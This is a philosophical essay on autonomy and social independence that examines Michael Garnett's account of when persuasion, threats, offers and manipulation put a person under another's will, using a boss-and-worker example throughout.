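# The reasonable-resistance test: social independence and manipulation

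## Influence, autonomy and independence from other people

Philosophers of autonomy ask what it takes for people to run their own lives. On many views, it depends in part on nobody else running their lives for them. But people influence each other constantly, and most of that influence looks nothing like control, so anyone who holds such a view has to explain how control differs from other kinds of influence.

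A boss who wants a worker to come in on Saturday could get her to do so in several ways. He might ask her, and she might agree because she likes him and has no other plans. He might threaten to sack her if she stays at home. He might go on about how much he has done for her, and how the rest of the team will suffer, until she feels too guilty to say no. Or he might show her the order book, so that she sees the firm will lose its largest customer unless someone finishes a job by Monday, and decides that coming in makes sense. In all four cases, she comes in because of something the boss did to get her there.

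Most people would probably say that she is under her boss's control when he threatens to fire her, but not when he asks or argues. The case where he makes her feel guilty is harder and seems to depend on the details. If she had promised to cover this shift and then forgot, a reminder that leaves her feeling guilty is not obviously an abuse. If he made up the part about the team, it starts to look like an abuse. The details of a threat matter too. "Come in or I'll be a bit grumpy on Monday" is also a threat, but it would be odd to say that it puts her under his control.

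### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Rational persuasion is influencing someone by offering evidence or arguments that the persuader thinks are good and letting her judge them for herself. The order book is an example. Coercion is getting someone to act by making the consequences of refusal so bad that she has no acceptable alternative. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver's definition, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), already relies on the idea of reasonable resistance, since it describes coercion as using incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

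Manipulation is roughly influence that plays on a person's beliefs, feelings or habits of choice without giving her good reasons or coercing her. Common examples are guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and gaslighting, which means making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's. Defining manipulation as all influence other than coercion and rational persuasion would be too broad. A candidate who wears a suit to an interview creates an impression that one day's clothes hardly support, and a graphic picture of what smoking does to the lungs can move people who learn nothing new from it, but few would call either manipulative. If manipulation were defined this broadly and were always wrong, rational persuasion would be the only legitimate way to influence anyone.

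Philosophers have tried to give a better definition of manipulation in three main ways. Some hold that it bypasses or damages the target's reasoning, for instance because she does not notice the influence. Others treat it as trickery that leads her into a false belief, an unfitting emotion or some other faulty state of mind. A third group treats it as pressure that makes refusal worse for her but falls short of coercion. The guilty worker's case can fit more than one of these accounts, depending on the details. Her boss tricks her if he exaggerates the harm to the team, and pressures her if he keeps at it until giving in is easier than listening to him. Some philosophers accept "trickery or pressure" as the full definition, and a minority doubt that manipulation can be defined at all.

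In debates about free will, "manipulation" can mean rewriting most of a person's mind, say by brain surgery or supernatural intervention. The boss does nothing of that kind. In everyday use the word also tends to condemn, so it is easy to confuse the question of whether he controls her with the question of whether he wrongs her. Michael Garnett's *Freedom and Indoctrination* (2015) discusses parents who make a small child put her shoes on. They dictate what she does, and they may be fully justified in doing so.

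Nudges are a contested case. A nudge is a deliberate change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing options or making them expensive or difficult. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced the term for influences meant to improve people's choices. A cafeteria manager nudges customers by putting the healthier food at eye level, and a surgeon nudges a patient by describing an operation as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that more patients choose the operation when they hear the survival figure. The boss could also nudge, by sending round a Saturday rota with the worker's name already on it and inviting anyone who cannot come to cross out their name.

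Philosophers disagree about which nudges manipulate. Defenders of nudges point out that some steering is unavoidable, since the surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a subway car so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into each other. One passenger takes advantage of the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door, making him late for his interview. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable plainly does not excuse the shove. Similarly, the fact that people cannot avoid influencing each other does not settle which deliberate influences are acceptable.

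### Autonomy and Raz's independence condition

To be autonomous is to govern oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) defines autonomy more fully as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulative or distorting external forces. As many philosophers use the words, autonomy is a narrower notion than freedom, which concerns whether people can do what they want. Autonomy concerns whether the wants that move them are really theirs.

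Both choices and people can be autonomous. Local autonomy belongs to a single choice, such as a patient's agreement to an operation. Global autonomy is a lasting feature of a person or a life. Someone can have one without the other. A smoker who cannot quit may lack autonomy over cigarettes and still be autonomous in general, and someone can autonomously choose a way of life that leaves her with less autonomy from then on. The worker's case, as told so far, is local because it concerns one Saturday. If she could not afford to lose her job, and her boss could get her to do nearly anything by threatening to fire her, that would be a fact about her life, and it would still be true in a month when he wanted nothing from her.

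Joseph Raz gave one of the most influential accounts of the global kind in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). For Raz, an autonomous person is part author of her own life. According to Burra's *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (2016), Raz thinks this requires three conditions. The first is having certain mental abilities, such as rational competence, the ability to plan and some self-awareness. The second is having an adequate range of options. Raz gives two examples of people who lack this: the Man in the Pit, who can choose only among trivial things, and the Hounded Woman, who can think of nothing except how to stay alive. The third is independence, by which Raz means freedom from coercion and manipulation.

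Independence is a separate condition from having options because, on Raz's view, coercion does more than take options away. Coercion and manipulation both subject one person's will to another's, which makes them incompatible with autonomy. On Burra's reading, Raz holds that deliberate interference always invades autonomy, while natural conditions that leave a person with exactly the same choice need not.

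Suppose that a flood has soaked half the stock, and the firm will fold unless the worker spends Saturday drying out the rest. She must come in or lose her job, which is the same choice she faces when the boss threatens to sack her, but in the flood nobody is using the job to make her come in. Manipulation also supports Raz's point, because a manipulator can invade someone's autonomy without taking away any options.

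In a passage Penner quotes in *Taking Raz Seriously*, Raz wrote that independence "cannot be reduced to any of the others" and that autonomy "is in part a social ideal". *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) defends the claim that Raz's whole account is deeply relational.

Some philosophers treat independence as less fundamental. According to one line of thought in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the capacity to rule oneself is the core of autonomy, and independence has no fixed meaning until we know which kinds of it self-rule requires. This view has some merit. Nobody is independent of other people in every respect, and "freedom from manipulation" is not much help as a condition until somebody says what manipulation is. Raz discussed the independence condition rather briefly. But I think the objection shows only that the condition needs to be specified, and the flood is still a reason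 to think that it is a separate one.

### Accounts with and without other people in them

Michael Garnett's *The Autonomous Life* (2014) sorts accounts of autonomy by whether their conditions refer essentially to other people. The conditions of a purely non-social account do not. Harry Frankfurt's account is a well-known example. It holds, roughly, that a person acts autonomously when she wants to be moved by the desire that actually moves her. On this account, the worker would be autonomous on Saturday if she looked at her reasons for coming in and wholeheartedly accepted them as her own. Someone who holds a non-social view can still grant that people only become autonomous through a decent upbringing, because the view is about what autonomy consists in, not how people acquire it.

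Manipulation can also shape how a person reflects on her motives. Suppose the boss has spent years teaching the worker that a decent person would be loyal to him. She may examine her guilt about Saturday, approve of it, and come in wholeheartedly. But if he instilled the standards by which she judges her guilt, her approval is weak evidence that she is governing herself.

Hybrid views of autonomy add conditions about other people, for example that nobody coerces, deceives or dominates the person. Garnett counts Raz among the hybrid theorists. Garnett himself defends a purely social view, which has only conditions of this sort. He holds that autonomy is resistance to being subject to other people's wills. Critical reflection and a sense of one's own worth still matter on his account because they make a person harder to control.

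On this view, a smoker who cannot quit is no less autonomous for it, provided that nobody else is getting her to smoke. Some readers will dislike this consequence, but Garnett can still say that she lacks freedom, which he uses as a broader term covering a person's options and the internal obstacles to them. His "autonomy" covers roughly what Raz's independence condition covers, and he regards their disagreement over the word as largely terminological. But using the word this way makes his account depend heavily on when a person counts as subject to someone else's will.

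### Changing the options and changing the chooser

A person's opportunity set is the options open to her and their consequences. Her preference set is the desires, beliefs and values she uses to choose among those options. Anyone who wants her to choose differently can try to change either set.

Before the boss says anything, the worker can keep her job whether she comes in on Saturday or stays at home, and she would rather stay at home. The threat changes her opportunity set, because staying at home now means losing the job. Her preferences stay the same, and given them she comes in. An offer of double pay would also change her opportunity set, by improving the option of coming in. The order book changes her beliefs about her options but not the options themselves. The guilt trip changes how much she values a free Saturday relative to the needs of the team. The rota with her name on it leaves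 her options almost unchanged and relies on her tendency to let things stand.

The distinction is not always clear. If the boss sulks for a week whenever anyone refuses him, staying at home means putting up with a week of sulking, so his apparent appeal to her feelings also changes her options.

Control can occur on either side of this distinction. Garnett observes that most threats subject a person to another's will and most offers do not, although both change the person's options. Manipulation and rational persuasion both change the preference set, but much rational persuasion leaves people independent. Knowing whether the boss changed the worker's options or preferences therefore does not tell us whether he controls the worker.

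### The appeal to reasonable resistance

One proposal is that a person is not under another's control if she could reasonably be expected to resist his influence. Garnett's account has two conditions, one of which is of this kind and is stated for threats and offers.

The proposal is attractive because it allows for most everyday influence without implying that all of it is harmless. It distinguishes a threat to fire someone from a threat to be in a bad mood, whereas defining control as "any threat" would treat them alike. It also fits the ordinary thought that someone who could easily have said no has little ground to complain that another person made her do it. And it does not imply that the hermit is the model of an independent person. Garnett agrees that withdrawing from society can make someone harder to control, but he thinks it sacrifices too much love, friendship and community, and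 that people can be autonomous within society.

It is much less clear whether the proposal can also handle the guilty worker. She keeps her job whatever she does, so the question is whether anyone could fairly expect her to disappoint a boss who has made her feel terrible about doing so. The answer depends on what "reasonably" means, which Garnett deliberately leaves to his readers.

The proposal also gives only a sufficient condition for independence. A person is independent if she could reasonably resist an influence, but it does not follow that every influence she could not reasonably resist puts her under someone's control. The order book may be so convincing that it would be unreasonable not to believe it. She has still made up her own mind about Saturday, but her power to resist can't explain why.

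## What it is to be subject to another's will: Garnett's account

Garnett builds his account of control on the weaker idea of getting someone to do something. A gets B to do x when B does x because A acted in order to bring that about. The boss gets the worker to come in on Saturday whether he asks, threatens, makes her feel guilty or shows her the order book. The flood does not get her to do anything, because it has no aims. The boss also does not get her to come in if she merely overhears him telling his wife about the backlog and decides to help.

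Getting someone to do something comes in degrees. For Garnett, the degree depends on how much A's action contributed to causing what B did, which he measures by how much it raised the probability that B would do it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the worker had a 48% chance of coming in anyway and a hint from the boss raised it to 50%. If she then comes in, it would be a stretch to say that he got her to. If the hint raised the chance from 10% to 95%, he clearly got her to come in.

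Garnett does not say how to compare increases that start from different probabilities. A rise from 1% to 10% makes an act ten times as likely, but B will still probably not do it. This matters most when someone influences many people slightly. An advertiser who raises a million people's chance of buying something from 1% to 1.1% will make about a thousand extra sales, but on this measure has got each customer to buy only to a very small degree.

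A large rise in probability is also not enough for control. The order book might raise the worker's probability from 10% to 95%, just as a threat to sack her would. Garnett therefore adds two conditions that can leave a person independent however strongly someone influences her.

### The two conditions

Other things being equal, a person does not become subject to someone's will just by agreeing to a request. Garnett thinks the same is true of trivial threats and offers, provided one could still reasonably expect the person to resist them if she wanted to. Stated exactly, the reasonable-resistance condition is that when A uses a threat or an offer to get B to do x, A does not subject B to his will if B believes the consequences of refusing would not have been bad enough to make refusal unreasonable.

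A worker therefore remains independent when threatened with a grumpy Monday, but not when threatened with being fired. Conditional offers can also put someone under another's will if they are for something she cannot do without. Garnett leaves open how bad the consequences must be and how much B's own temperament matters.

The conformity-of-wills condition comes from the thought that an influence B accepts is not foreign to her. A does not subject B to his will if B would endorse A's intention to get her to do x by these means, were she to know of it. B must endorse the means as well as the result. A worker who is glad she came in on Saturday might still object to how her boss got her there.

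In Garnett's example, a man hires a hypnotist to help him quit smoking. Hypnosis does not give him reasons, but he asked for it, so her will is not foreign to him. If she also secretly gives him a desire to buy her book, he is subject to her will with regard to the book. Rational persuasion usually leaves people independent because most of them are also happy for others to try to convince them of the truth with good reasons.

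Suppose a parent does not want anyone to convince her that her missing child is probably dead, and someone convinces her anyway. Garnett holds that this person has subjected her to his will, even if his evidence was good. The person set out to change her mind by a means that she had not agreed to and would have rejected. This is probably the hardest of Garnett's verdicts to accept, because it can seem that the evidence convinced her and the person only presented it. But as with the small child's shoes, control need not be wrong, and a police officer could be right to tell the parent what the evidence suggests.

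In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett adds the case of a religious fundamentalist who cares more about keeping her faith than about following the evidence. Forcing her to listen to atheist arguments would subject her to a foreign will, however rational the arguments were. But he thinks many people are happy for charities to appeal to their emotions rather than just give them facts and figures. So on his view, whether an influence controls someone depends less on whether it is rational than on what that person thinks of it.

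That paper also weakens the condition. B no longer has to endorse A's intention, as long as she is capable of understanding it and would not repudiate it. The change matters for influences that people don't care about. A shopper who learns that a supermarket plays slow music to keep customers browsing might be indifferent. She does not endorse the plan, so she is subject to the supermarket's will under the 2014 wording but not under the 2015 wording. The later version seems better, since it is odd to think that a shop controls people merely because they are indifferent to its tricks.

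*Coercion* (Garnett 2018) uses a different test for conformity when the influence works through a person's options, comparing A's reasons with B's. If A gives B a painkiller so that she can stop hurting, and B takes it to stop hurting, they act for the same reason and A's will is not foreign to her, even if she had no bearable alternative. If A also wants her to test a new drug and she does not share that aim, she is subject to his will in the testing but not in the pain relief. This test can give a different result from the earlier ones, for example when B knows that A wants to test the drug and does not share the aim, but has no objection to his pursuing it.

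### The full definition

A subjects B to his will when he gets her to do something and neither condition holds. But Garnett thinks someone can be subject to another's will even if no one subjects her to it. He imagines a husband who flies into violent rages when his desires go unsatisfied, so that his wife's only reasonable choice is to satisfy them. The husband hardly thinks about her and isn't trying to get her to do this. It would be strange if that made her more independent, so Garnett drops the requirement of intention in cases like hers.

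The result is a definition that he calls "unavoidably convoluted". Let p be anything A might want, R the reasonable-resistance condition and C the conformity-of-wills condition. B is subject to A's will if and only if all three of these are true:

1. A's desire that p causes B to try to make p true.
2. If this happens through a change to B's opportunity set, then R does not hold and C does not hold.
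3. If it happens in any other way, then A intends to get B to make p true, and C does not hold.

Suppose the husband wants dinner on the table at seven. His desire causes his wife to try to have it ready by changing her options, because a late dinner now means violence. No one could reasonably expect her to risk that, so R does not hold. C is harder to apply, because it concerns what B would think of A's intention, and the husband has no intention here. The natural repair is to ask whether she would endorse being moved by his desires in this way, and presumably she would not.

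Influence on preferences does require an intention. Garnett does not explain why, but one can see the point. A worker might come to share her boss's love of the trade simply because she admires him. If he would like everyone to love it but never tried to pass it on, it would be strange to say that her new enthusiasm puts her under his will.

Because only one of the routes requires intention, the verdict on a case can depend on which route it falls under. Take a father who never tells his son to study law but is visibly miserable whenever the son mentions anything else. If his misery is a consequence the son has to live with, the father has changed his son's options, and the son can be subject to his will even if the father didn't intend it. If the misery only makes law seem more attractive, the son is subject to his father's will only if the father meant it to have that effect. On both routes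 the definition starts from a desire of A's, so an AI system could take A's place only if it had something that counts as a will.

### The narrow and broad readings

In the three-clause definition, the reasonable-resistance condition appears only where A's desire works through B's options. When A deliberately works on B's preferences, only the conformity-of-wills condition can keep B independent. This seems deliberate, since earlier in the same paper Garnett pairs reasonable resistance with meddling in people's options and endorsement with meddling in their preferences.

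In *Autonomy as Social Independence*, a short reply to his critic Steven Weimer that went into print in 2015, Garnett (2014) omits the restriction to threats and offers. He summarises the condition by saying that someone is not subject to your will if they can be "reasonably expected to resist your influence".

On the narrow reading, the reasonable-resistance condition applies only to threats, offers and other changes to a person's options. On the broad reading, it applies to every kind of influence, including manipulation and persuasion. The readings differ on whether the guilty worker is subject to her boss's will. Suppose she would resent the guilt trip if she understood what he was doing, but could have resisted the guilt without much trouble. On the narrow reading she is subject to his will, since he influenced her preferences in a way she would reject. On the broad reading she is not,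 because she could reasonably have resisted.

The narrow reading is better supported as an interpretation of Garnett. The sentence in the reply summarises the earlier paper, and he gives no sign of wanting to revise it. In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, he judges influence on preferences by conformity of wills alone. By 2018, he distinguishes three ways to subject a person to one's will: physical compulsion, arranging their options and arranging their preferences. He says that each needs its own account but gives one only for options, where he keeps a threshold for how bad the alternative must be.

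The narrow reading has some odd results as a view about control, though. Garnett holds that someone who gives in to a trivial threat, such as a threat to pour her tea down the sink, is not even slightly subject to a foreign will. But if a colleague flatters her into making the tea, and she would be mildly annoyed to find out, then on the narrow reading she is subject to his will.

Garnett can say that she is only slightly subject to it. In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, he makes the degree of subjection depend on how strongly B would repudiate A's intention, how far A raised the probability of the act, and how specific A's intention was. (Someone who gets you to stay in your room controls you more than someone who gets you to stay in the country.) The flattery could be low on all three. But she would still be subject to it, and it's hard to see why a tiny threat should be completely exempt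 when a tiny bit of flattery is not.

Bluffs add to the difficulties with the 2014 definition. A boss who threatens to be grumpy on Monday, and would be, has changed the worker's options. If he makes the same threat but would have forgotten it by Monday, he has changed only her beliefs. Taken literally, the definition then excludes the real threat as trivial but counts the bluff as control, provided she would object to it. Garnett seems unlikely to have intended this, since his 2018 account treats making B falsely believe that she has no acceptable alternative the same as actually leaving her without one.

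The broad reading avoids both results, but applying it requires an explanation of what resisting amounts to when refusal carries no penalty. Garnett's exact wording concerns the consequences B thinks she would suffer by refusing. A guilt trip need not add any consequences beyond the guilt itself, and a person who does not notice an influence has no occasion to refuse it.

On either reading, the condition makes no difference to people who resist. B is subject to A's will only if she at least tries to do what A wants. If the worker stays at home and loses her job, she was not subject to her boss's will on Saturday, even though no one could reasonably have expected her to refuse. Garnett holds the same view of coercion, and compares it to deception, since a lie that nobody believes has not deceived anyone. He also thinks there is a distinctive good in standing firm against people who try to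 push us around, although what we lose by doing so will often outweigh that good.

The condition therefore matters for people who gave way but could have held out. The worker might come in to avoid a grumpy boss just because she had no plans and refusing wasn't worth the bother. The fact that she gave way is little evidence that she couldn't have refused, and a boss who always gets his way with small threats may just be asking for things people don't mind giving.

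### Autonomy and luck

So far this is an account of what happens on particular occasions. Garnett identifies autonomy with resistance to control, which a person can lack even if nobody ever controls her. Garnett does not think an easily manipulated person is autonomous just because she is lucky enough never to meet a manipulator. Someone who is very hard to control may still be highly autonomous even if bad luck puts her under another's will on an isolated occasion.

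Garnett illustrates this with a slave whose master has no interest in owning slaves. The master inherited him, feels under pressure not to free him, and mostly leaves him alone. On most days, the master's will may not affect anything the slave does. But the master could take control of him at any time, with the law's support, and Garnett considers him just as open to control as a slave with a crueller master.

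This idea belongs to republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that contrasts freedom with domination. For Philip Pettit, whose *Republicanism* (1997) Garnett discusses, one person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in her choices, whether or not he ever does. Garnett agrees that independence must hold across a range of possible situations, not just the actual one. But he thinks republicans have understood it too narrowly by concentrating on coercion and on protection by institutions. He argues that psychological manipulation can also threaten independence and that personal qualities can help protect it. He takes no position on Pettit's further claim that the state should minimise domination.

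Pettit and Garnett use the phrase "subjection to the will of another" differently. Pettit means domination itself, while Garnett means actual control. In Pettit's sense, the slave is subject to his master's will even when his master leaves him alone. In Garnett's sense, he is not subject to it at those times, but he still lacks autonomy because he could so easily become subject to it.

Garnett uses the term "autonomy trait" for any property that makes a person less likely to be subject to others' wills. Legal protection is one, as the example of the slave shows. Another is a sense of one's own worth, meaning confidence that one is about as good as other people at forming true beliefs and making decisions. People with this confidence may recheck their evidence when someone disagrees with them, but they keep their belief if the evidence still looks good. Someone who thinks herself less competent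 than everyone else will tend to assume that the other person is right, whatever she makes of the reasons. In the film *Gaslight* (1944), Gregory makes his wife Paula think that she is losing her mind, to stop her from finding out about his crimes. Once she has lost confidence in her own judgment, he no longer needs to persuade her that he is right.

The capacity for critical reflection protects people against those who shaped them in the past. Garnett imagines two schools. Indoctrination High instils beliefs and values that its pupils never question, while Enlightened College teaches its pupils to examine what they learn and revise it if necessary. A graduate of Enlightened College will have changed some of her beliefs, and when she acts on the new ones she is not doing what her teachers had in mind. Even when she acts on a belief she has kept, she could have revised it, so her teachers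 did less than those at Indoctrination High to raise the probability that she would act as they intended. The same measure distinguished the boss's hint from his threat, but here it applies to influence over decades.

No single trait is necessary or sufficient for autonomy. People need enough resistance to pass some threshold, which Garnett does not specify, and they can reach it through different combinations of traits. Some of these traits, such as arrogance, are not worth having. A person who wildly overrates his own judgement is hard to influence, and this makes him more autonomous. Garnett accepts this but says that arrogance is a bad way to achieve autonomy.

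Close relationships are harder to fit into Garnett's account. *Intimacy, Autonomy and (Non) Domination* raises the problem for views that tie autonomy to non-domination. Intimacy exposes people to suffering they could not otherwise undergo, and this vulnerability looks structurally similar to the kind found in oppressive workplaces. Garnett has a partial answer. Most of what people do for those they love is unforced, and where they do feel they have no choice, as with a hungry baby, they usually share the other's aim. This shows that loving someone need not involve actually being controlled, but not that people who love remain hard to control. A person who cannot imagine life without her partner is in a poor position to refuse his demands if he threatens to leave. Garnett probably has to say that intimacy reduces most people's autonomy somewhat and that it's usually worth it. His threshold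 helps here, because people can lose some resistance and still have enough to meet it.

### Weimer's objection

Many theorists take self-rule to be rule by a privileged part of the person, such as her considered values or her capacity to reason. This part is often called the deep or authentic self. Garnett (2011), in *Taking the self out of self-rule*, had already argued against this view. He claims that the "self" in "self-rule" works like the "self" in "self-adhesive". A self-adhesive envelope sticks to itself without having a self that does the sticking. He thinks that even if people have deep selves, it is arbitrary to say that a person rules herself only when that part is in charge.

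He also denies that the deep self can explain what it is for other people to rule us. Someone who gives in to a threat may choose rationally and wholeheartedly, given her options, so coercion need not disturb her deep self. Deception is similar. In an example he takes from Alfred Mele, an investment firm gives Connie false figures so that she will rationally choose the policy that makes the firm the most money. Someone else could form the same false beliefs by picking up an old brochure by mistake, and reason from them in the same way. Only Connie is under someone else's control, and nothing in her psychology explains the difference.

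Weimer replied in *Autonomy as Rule by the Self* (2014) that Garnett's account needs the deep self after all. As Garnett reports the argument, Weimer thinks that any plausible version of the account must require autonomous people to have inner traits such as critical rationality or integrity. The best explanation for this requirement, in his view, is that such traits help to make up a self that rules. This would explain why severely irrational people lack autonomy however well others protect them.

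Weimer also finds a ruling self in the definition of subjection. In both conditions, B's free choice to go along with an influence, or her endorsement of it, can make harmless what would otherwise have been control. Garnett could have given the same power to something outside her, such as her friends' approval. Weimer thinks the only good reason not to is that choosing and endorsing are acts of the person's real self.

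Garnett answers that he needs only a shallow notion of the person, on which all of a person's attitudes are hers, including the ones she is ashamed of. A's will is foreign to B unless it agrees with some of B's attitudes, and the attitudes of B's friends are not B's in any sense. In his example, Betty hides her friend Jane's car keys because Jane is drunk and wants to drive, and Jane rails against this. Garnett says that Jane is subject to Betty's will at that moment, even if she would be grateful when sober. The protest has to be Jane's, but it need not be rational or authentic. He thinks Betty is justified in taking away Jane's ability to direct herself, but that Jane still loses something of value.

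Jane does not strictly fit the 2014 definition, which requires B to try to bring about what A wants. Jane is trying to find her keys, not to stay off the road. Her case fits better with physical obstruction, which the 2018 paper treats separately. The point about endorsement still holds, but the example suggests that the three-clause definition does not cover everything Garnett wants to call subjection.

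The reply seems right about the approval of friends, since one does not need a theory of the deep self to see why other people's attitudes can't make A's will any less foreign to B. It is less clear that the shallow notion is enough when B's own attitudes conflict. Suppose Jane asked Betty at six o'clock to hide the keys if Jane got drunk, and at eleven Jane is furious but still partly remembers why she asked. Her anger and her earlier wish are both hers in the shallow sense, but they conflict over whether Betty should hide the keys. Garnett could go by whatever Jane would say at the time, but he would then need a reason to favour her anger over her standing wish, and the reason can't be that the anger is hers, because the wish is hers too.

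The reply also discusses only the conformity-of-wills condition, which Garnett thinks looks more vulnerable, and he does not separately defend the reasonable-resistance condition. To decide whether someone could reasonably have resisted, we have to decide which of her fears and habits to treat as obstacles she faces and which to treat as part of what she wants. A person with a phobia of confrontation might give in to a boss whom others would ignore, while wishing she didn't have the phobia. Drawing this distinction may not bring back the deep self, but Garnett has not shown that it doesn't. The problem is more pressing on the broad reading, because manipulators often exploit such fears and habits.

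Garnett says that he and Weimer have conflicting intuitions about irrational agents, and that the disagreement is too deep to resolve in a short reply. He grants that any agent must be minimally rational, but he thinks that a profoundly irrational person can be autonomous if others protect her, care for her and support her in pursuing her own ends. He is describing autonomy as part of a good life, not as a basis for consent or blame, so he does not claim that her consent to an operation would be valid or that she is responsible for what she does.

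He gives two reasons for this. When doctors commit someone to a psychiatric hospital against her will, they sacrifice her ability to live in her own way for the sake of other goods, and we overlook that sacrifice if we say she had no autonomy to lose. He also thinks one of the main purposes of the concept of autonomy is to protect misfits and eccentrics. A person, like a state, can be self-governing even if she governs herself badly.

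Neither reason seems decisive. Weimer could say that the patient's loss of liberty is bad enough, and that she can lose liberty without having autonomy. He could also set the standard for rationality low enough for most eccentrics to meet. O'Shea, in *Autonomy and Orthonomy* (2015), moves further from Garnett's view and argues that autonomy depends on being responsive to reasons.

Two of Garnett's claims are also in some tension. In the original paper, someone with low self-worth remains deficient in autonomy even if everyone around her happens to care for her. In the reply, caring relationships can make an irrational person autonomous. The claims fit together if the irrational person's friends would step in against a manipulator, while the friends of the person with low self-worth merely aren't manipulators. Garnett does not draw this distinction, but he needs something like it to distinguish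 being protected from being lucky.

### Why the definition is not circular

If all of B's attitudes count as hers, so do the ones a manipulator gave her. The boss who taught the worker to prize loyalty could then guilt-trip her as often as he liked without subjecting her to his will, because she would endorse it every time. Garnett rules this out by adding that B's endorsement does not count if it results from her earlier subjection to a foreign will.

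This definition looks circular because it uses subjection to define subjection. Garnett replies that it is only recursive. A recursive definition settles some cases by referring to others, until it reaches one it can settle directly. For example, a person's descendants are her children and the children of her descendants. This definition uses the word "descendants", but we can still apply it by tracing a family line back step by step to see whether it reaches one of her children.

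The same reasoning applies to the worker. She endorses the guilt trip because her boss taught her to prize loyalty, so we have to ask whether that teaching subjected her to his will. This depends on whether she would have endorsed it at the time. If she would have, we have to ask whether that endorsement came from earlier subjection, perhaps to her parents' will. The questions cannot go on forever, because nobody has had time to perform infinitely many actions. Eventually we reach an influence that she would not have endorsed, or something that nobody deliberately influenced.

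The regress does end, usually in childhood, but this causes a different problem. In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett requires that B be able to understand A's intention, and small children often are not. He accepts that they are subject to their parents' wills, usually for their own good. But most adults' endorsements depend partly on how their parents raised them. If any such dependence disqualified an endorsement, hardly anyone's would count, and even the smoker who hired the hypnotist would be subject to her will.

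Garnett needs to let the earlier subjection count by degrees here too. He already says that adults remain subject to their parents and teachers to an extent that depends on how probable and how specific those people made the result. He does not explicitly apply this to endorsement, but it would be natural to discount an endorsement only as far as earlier subjection accounts for it. A graduate of Enlightened College who hires a hypnotist is doing something that her teachers did not plan or make particularly likely. If a graduate of Indoctrination High approves of how his teachers taught him, his approval counts for much less, because it may be one of the things they taught him.

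## When refusing a threat or an offer is too much to ask

On the narrow reading of the reasonable-resistance condition, a person remains independent when someone has changed her options but refusing would still have been reasonable. Garnett names two ways standards of reasonableness can vary and does not choose between the results.

Standards for when refusal is unreasonable can differ in two ways. The first is how far they take account of the person's own psychology. A personal standard is applied to her as she is, with the fears and attachments she actually has, while an impersonal standard is applied to someone fairly ordinary in her position, as "reasonable person" tests in law tend to be. The second is sensitivity, or how bad refusing has to be. Under a sensitive standard, even a minor setback can make refusal unreasonable, while an insensitive one requires extreme hardship.

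Both are matters of degree, but their effects are clearest at the extremes. Garnett's example is a timid worker who finds the thought of standing up to his boss unpleasant. Suppose the boss threatens to shout at him in front of everyone on Monday unless he comes in on Saturday, and makes the same threat to a hardened colleague who would soon forget the shouting. Both come in, the colleague mainly because he has no plans and wants to avoid a fuss. At the other extreme, a woman gives a gunman her wallet because he threatens to shoot her. None of the three would endorse this treatment, so they could count as independent only under the reasonable-resistance condition.

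| | Low bar: minor setbacks count | High bar: only extreme hardship counts |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal standard** | Timid worker: subject to the boss's will. Hardened worker: independent. Gunman's victim: subject to the gunman's will. | Timid worker: independent. Hardened worker: independent. Gunman's victim: subject. |
| **Impersonal standard** | Timid worker: subject. Hardened worker: subject. Gunman's victim: subject. | Timid worker: independent. Hardened worker: independent. Gunman's victim: subject. |

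Every standard gives the same verdict on the gunman's victim, so her case doesn't help us choose between them. The verdict on the timid worker depends on how high the bar is. The hardened worker is subject to his boss's will only on the impersonal standard with a low bar, which is probably the least plausible verdict in the table. Most people would hate a public telling-off, but he barely minds, and it is odd to say that their dislike of it puts him under anyone's control.

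When the bar is high, the two standards give the same result for both workers, but only because ordinary timidity is much milder than extreme hardship. If the timid worker had a phobia of confrontation so severe that he would rather lose his home than face the shouting, he would be subject to his boss's will by the personal standard but independent by the impersonal one.

Another problem with a very low bar is that threats generally work by making refusal less pleasant. If any unpleasantness were enough, the condition would exempt hardly anyone except people like the hardened worker, who gave way for other reasons. Garnett points out that we could still distinguish a worker who obeys out of fear from one who cheerfully helps because he wants to. That is true, but the condition was also meant to exempt trivial threats, and a bar this low would not.

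In his 2018 paper, Garnett has in mind a threshold based on what Raz calls personal needs, which are what a person needs to have "the life he or she has or has set upon". Losing a job would often cross this threshold, and a telling-off rarely would. He lets readers set the threshold elsewhere, but he adds two restrictions. First, only hardship connected with the threat counts. Someone with terrible back pain will still be in pain if she defies a person who threatens to say something slightly mean about her, but her pain doesn't make the threat serious. Second, giving in must be a means of avoiding something bad. A fan who could not bear to miss her favourite band is not forced to go to the concert, because the only thing she would avoid by going is missing it.

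### Whose fears count

Garnett leans towards a personal standard because he is asking about subjection, not moral responsibility. He links this standard to what Richards calls the "pressure view" in *Acting Under Duress* (1987), and also refers readers to Benn and Weinstein's *Being Free to Act, and Being a Free Man* (1971) and Benditt's *Threats and Offers* (1977).

Suppose a night porter gives a burglar the master key because the burglar threatened to shout at him. The guests could fairly blame the porter, since putting up with some shouting is part of looking after a hotel. An impersonal standard captures this complaint. But the burglar also found a threat that terrified this particular porter into obeying. The guests can accept that the burglar controlled him and still think he should have refused.

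One of Garnett's later examples makes an even stronger case for the personal standard. A prisoner has spent so much of her life in jail that she is terrified of leaving. The warden wants information about a riot and threatens to have her released at once unless she talks. Most prisoners would welcome release, so an impersonal standard would presumably imply that she could reasonably have refused. But the threat is extremely effective against her, and the warden chose it for that reason. If she talks, it is hard to deny that he controlled her.

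Impersonal standards are more natural when someone has to decide whether an agreement should stand. Brunk, in *The Problem of Voluntariness and Coercion in the Negotiated Plea*, quotes Kenneth Kipnis's comparison between a defendant facing a plea bargain and a gunman's victim, which appeals to what would drive "reasonable people" to give in. A court that used a purely personal standard would have to investigate how frightened each defendant was. Similarly, an employer writing one policy for a thousand staff cannot know what each of them dreads. These are good reasons to use an impersonal standard in rules, but a threat that works only on unusual people may still control them.

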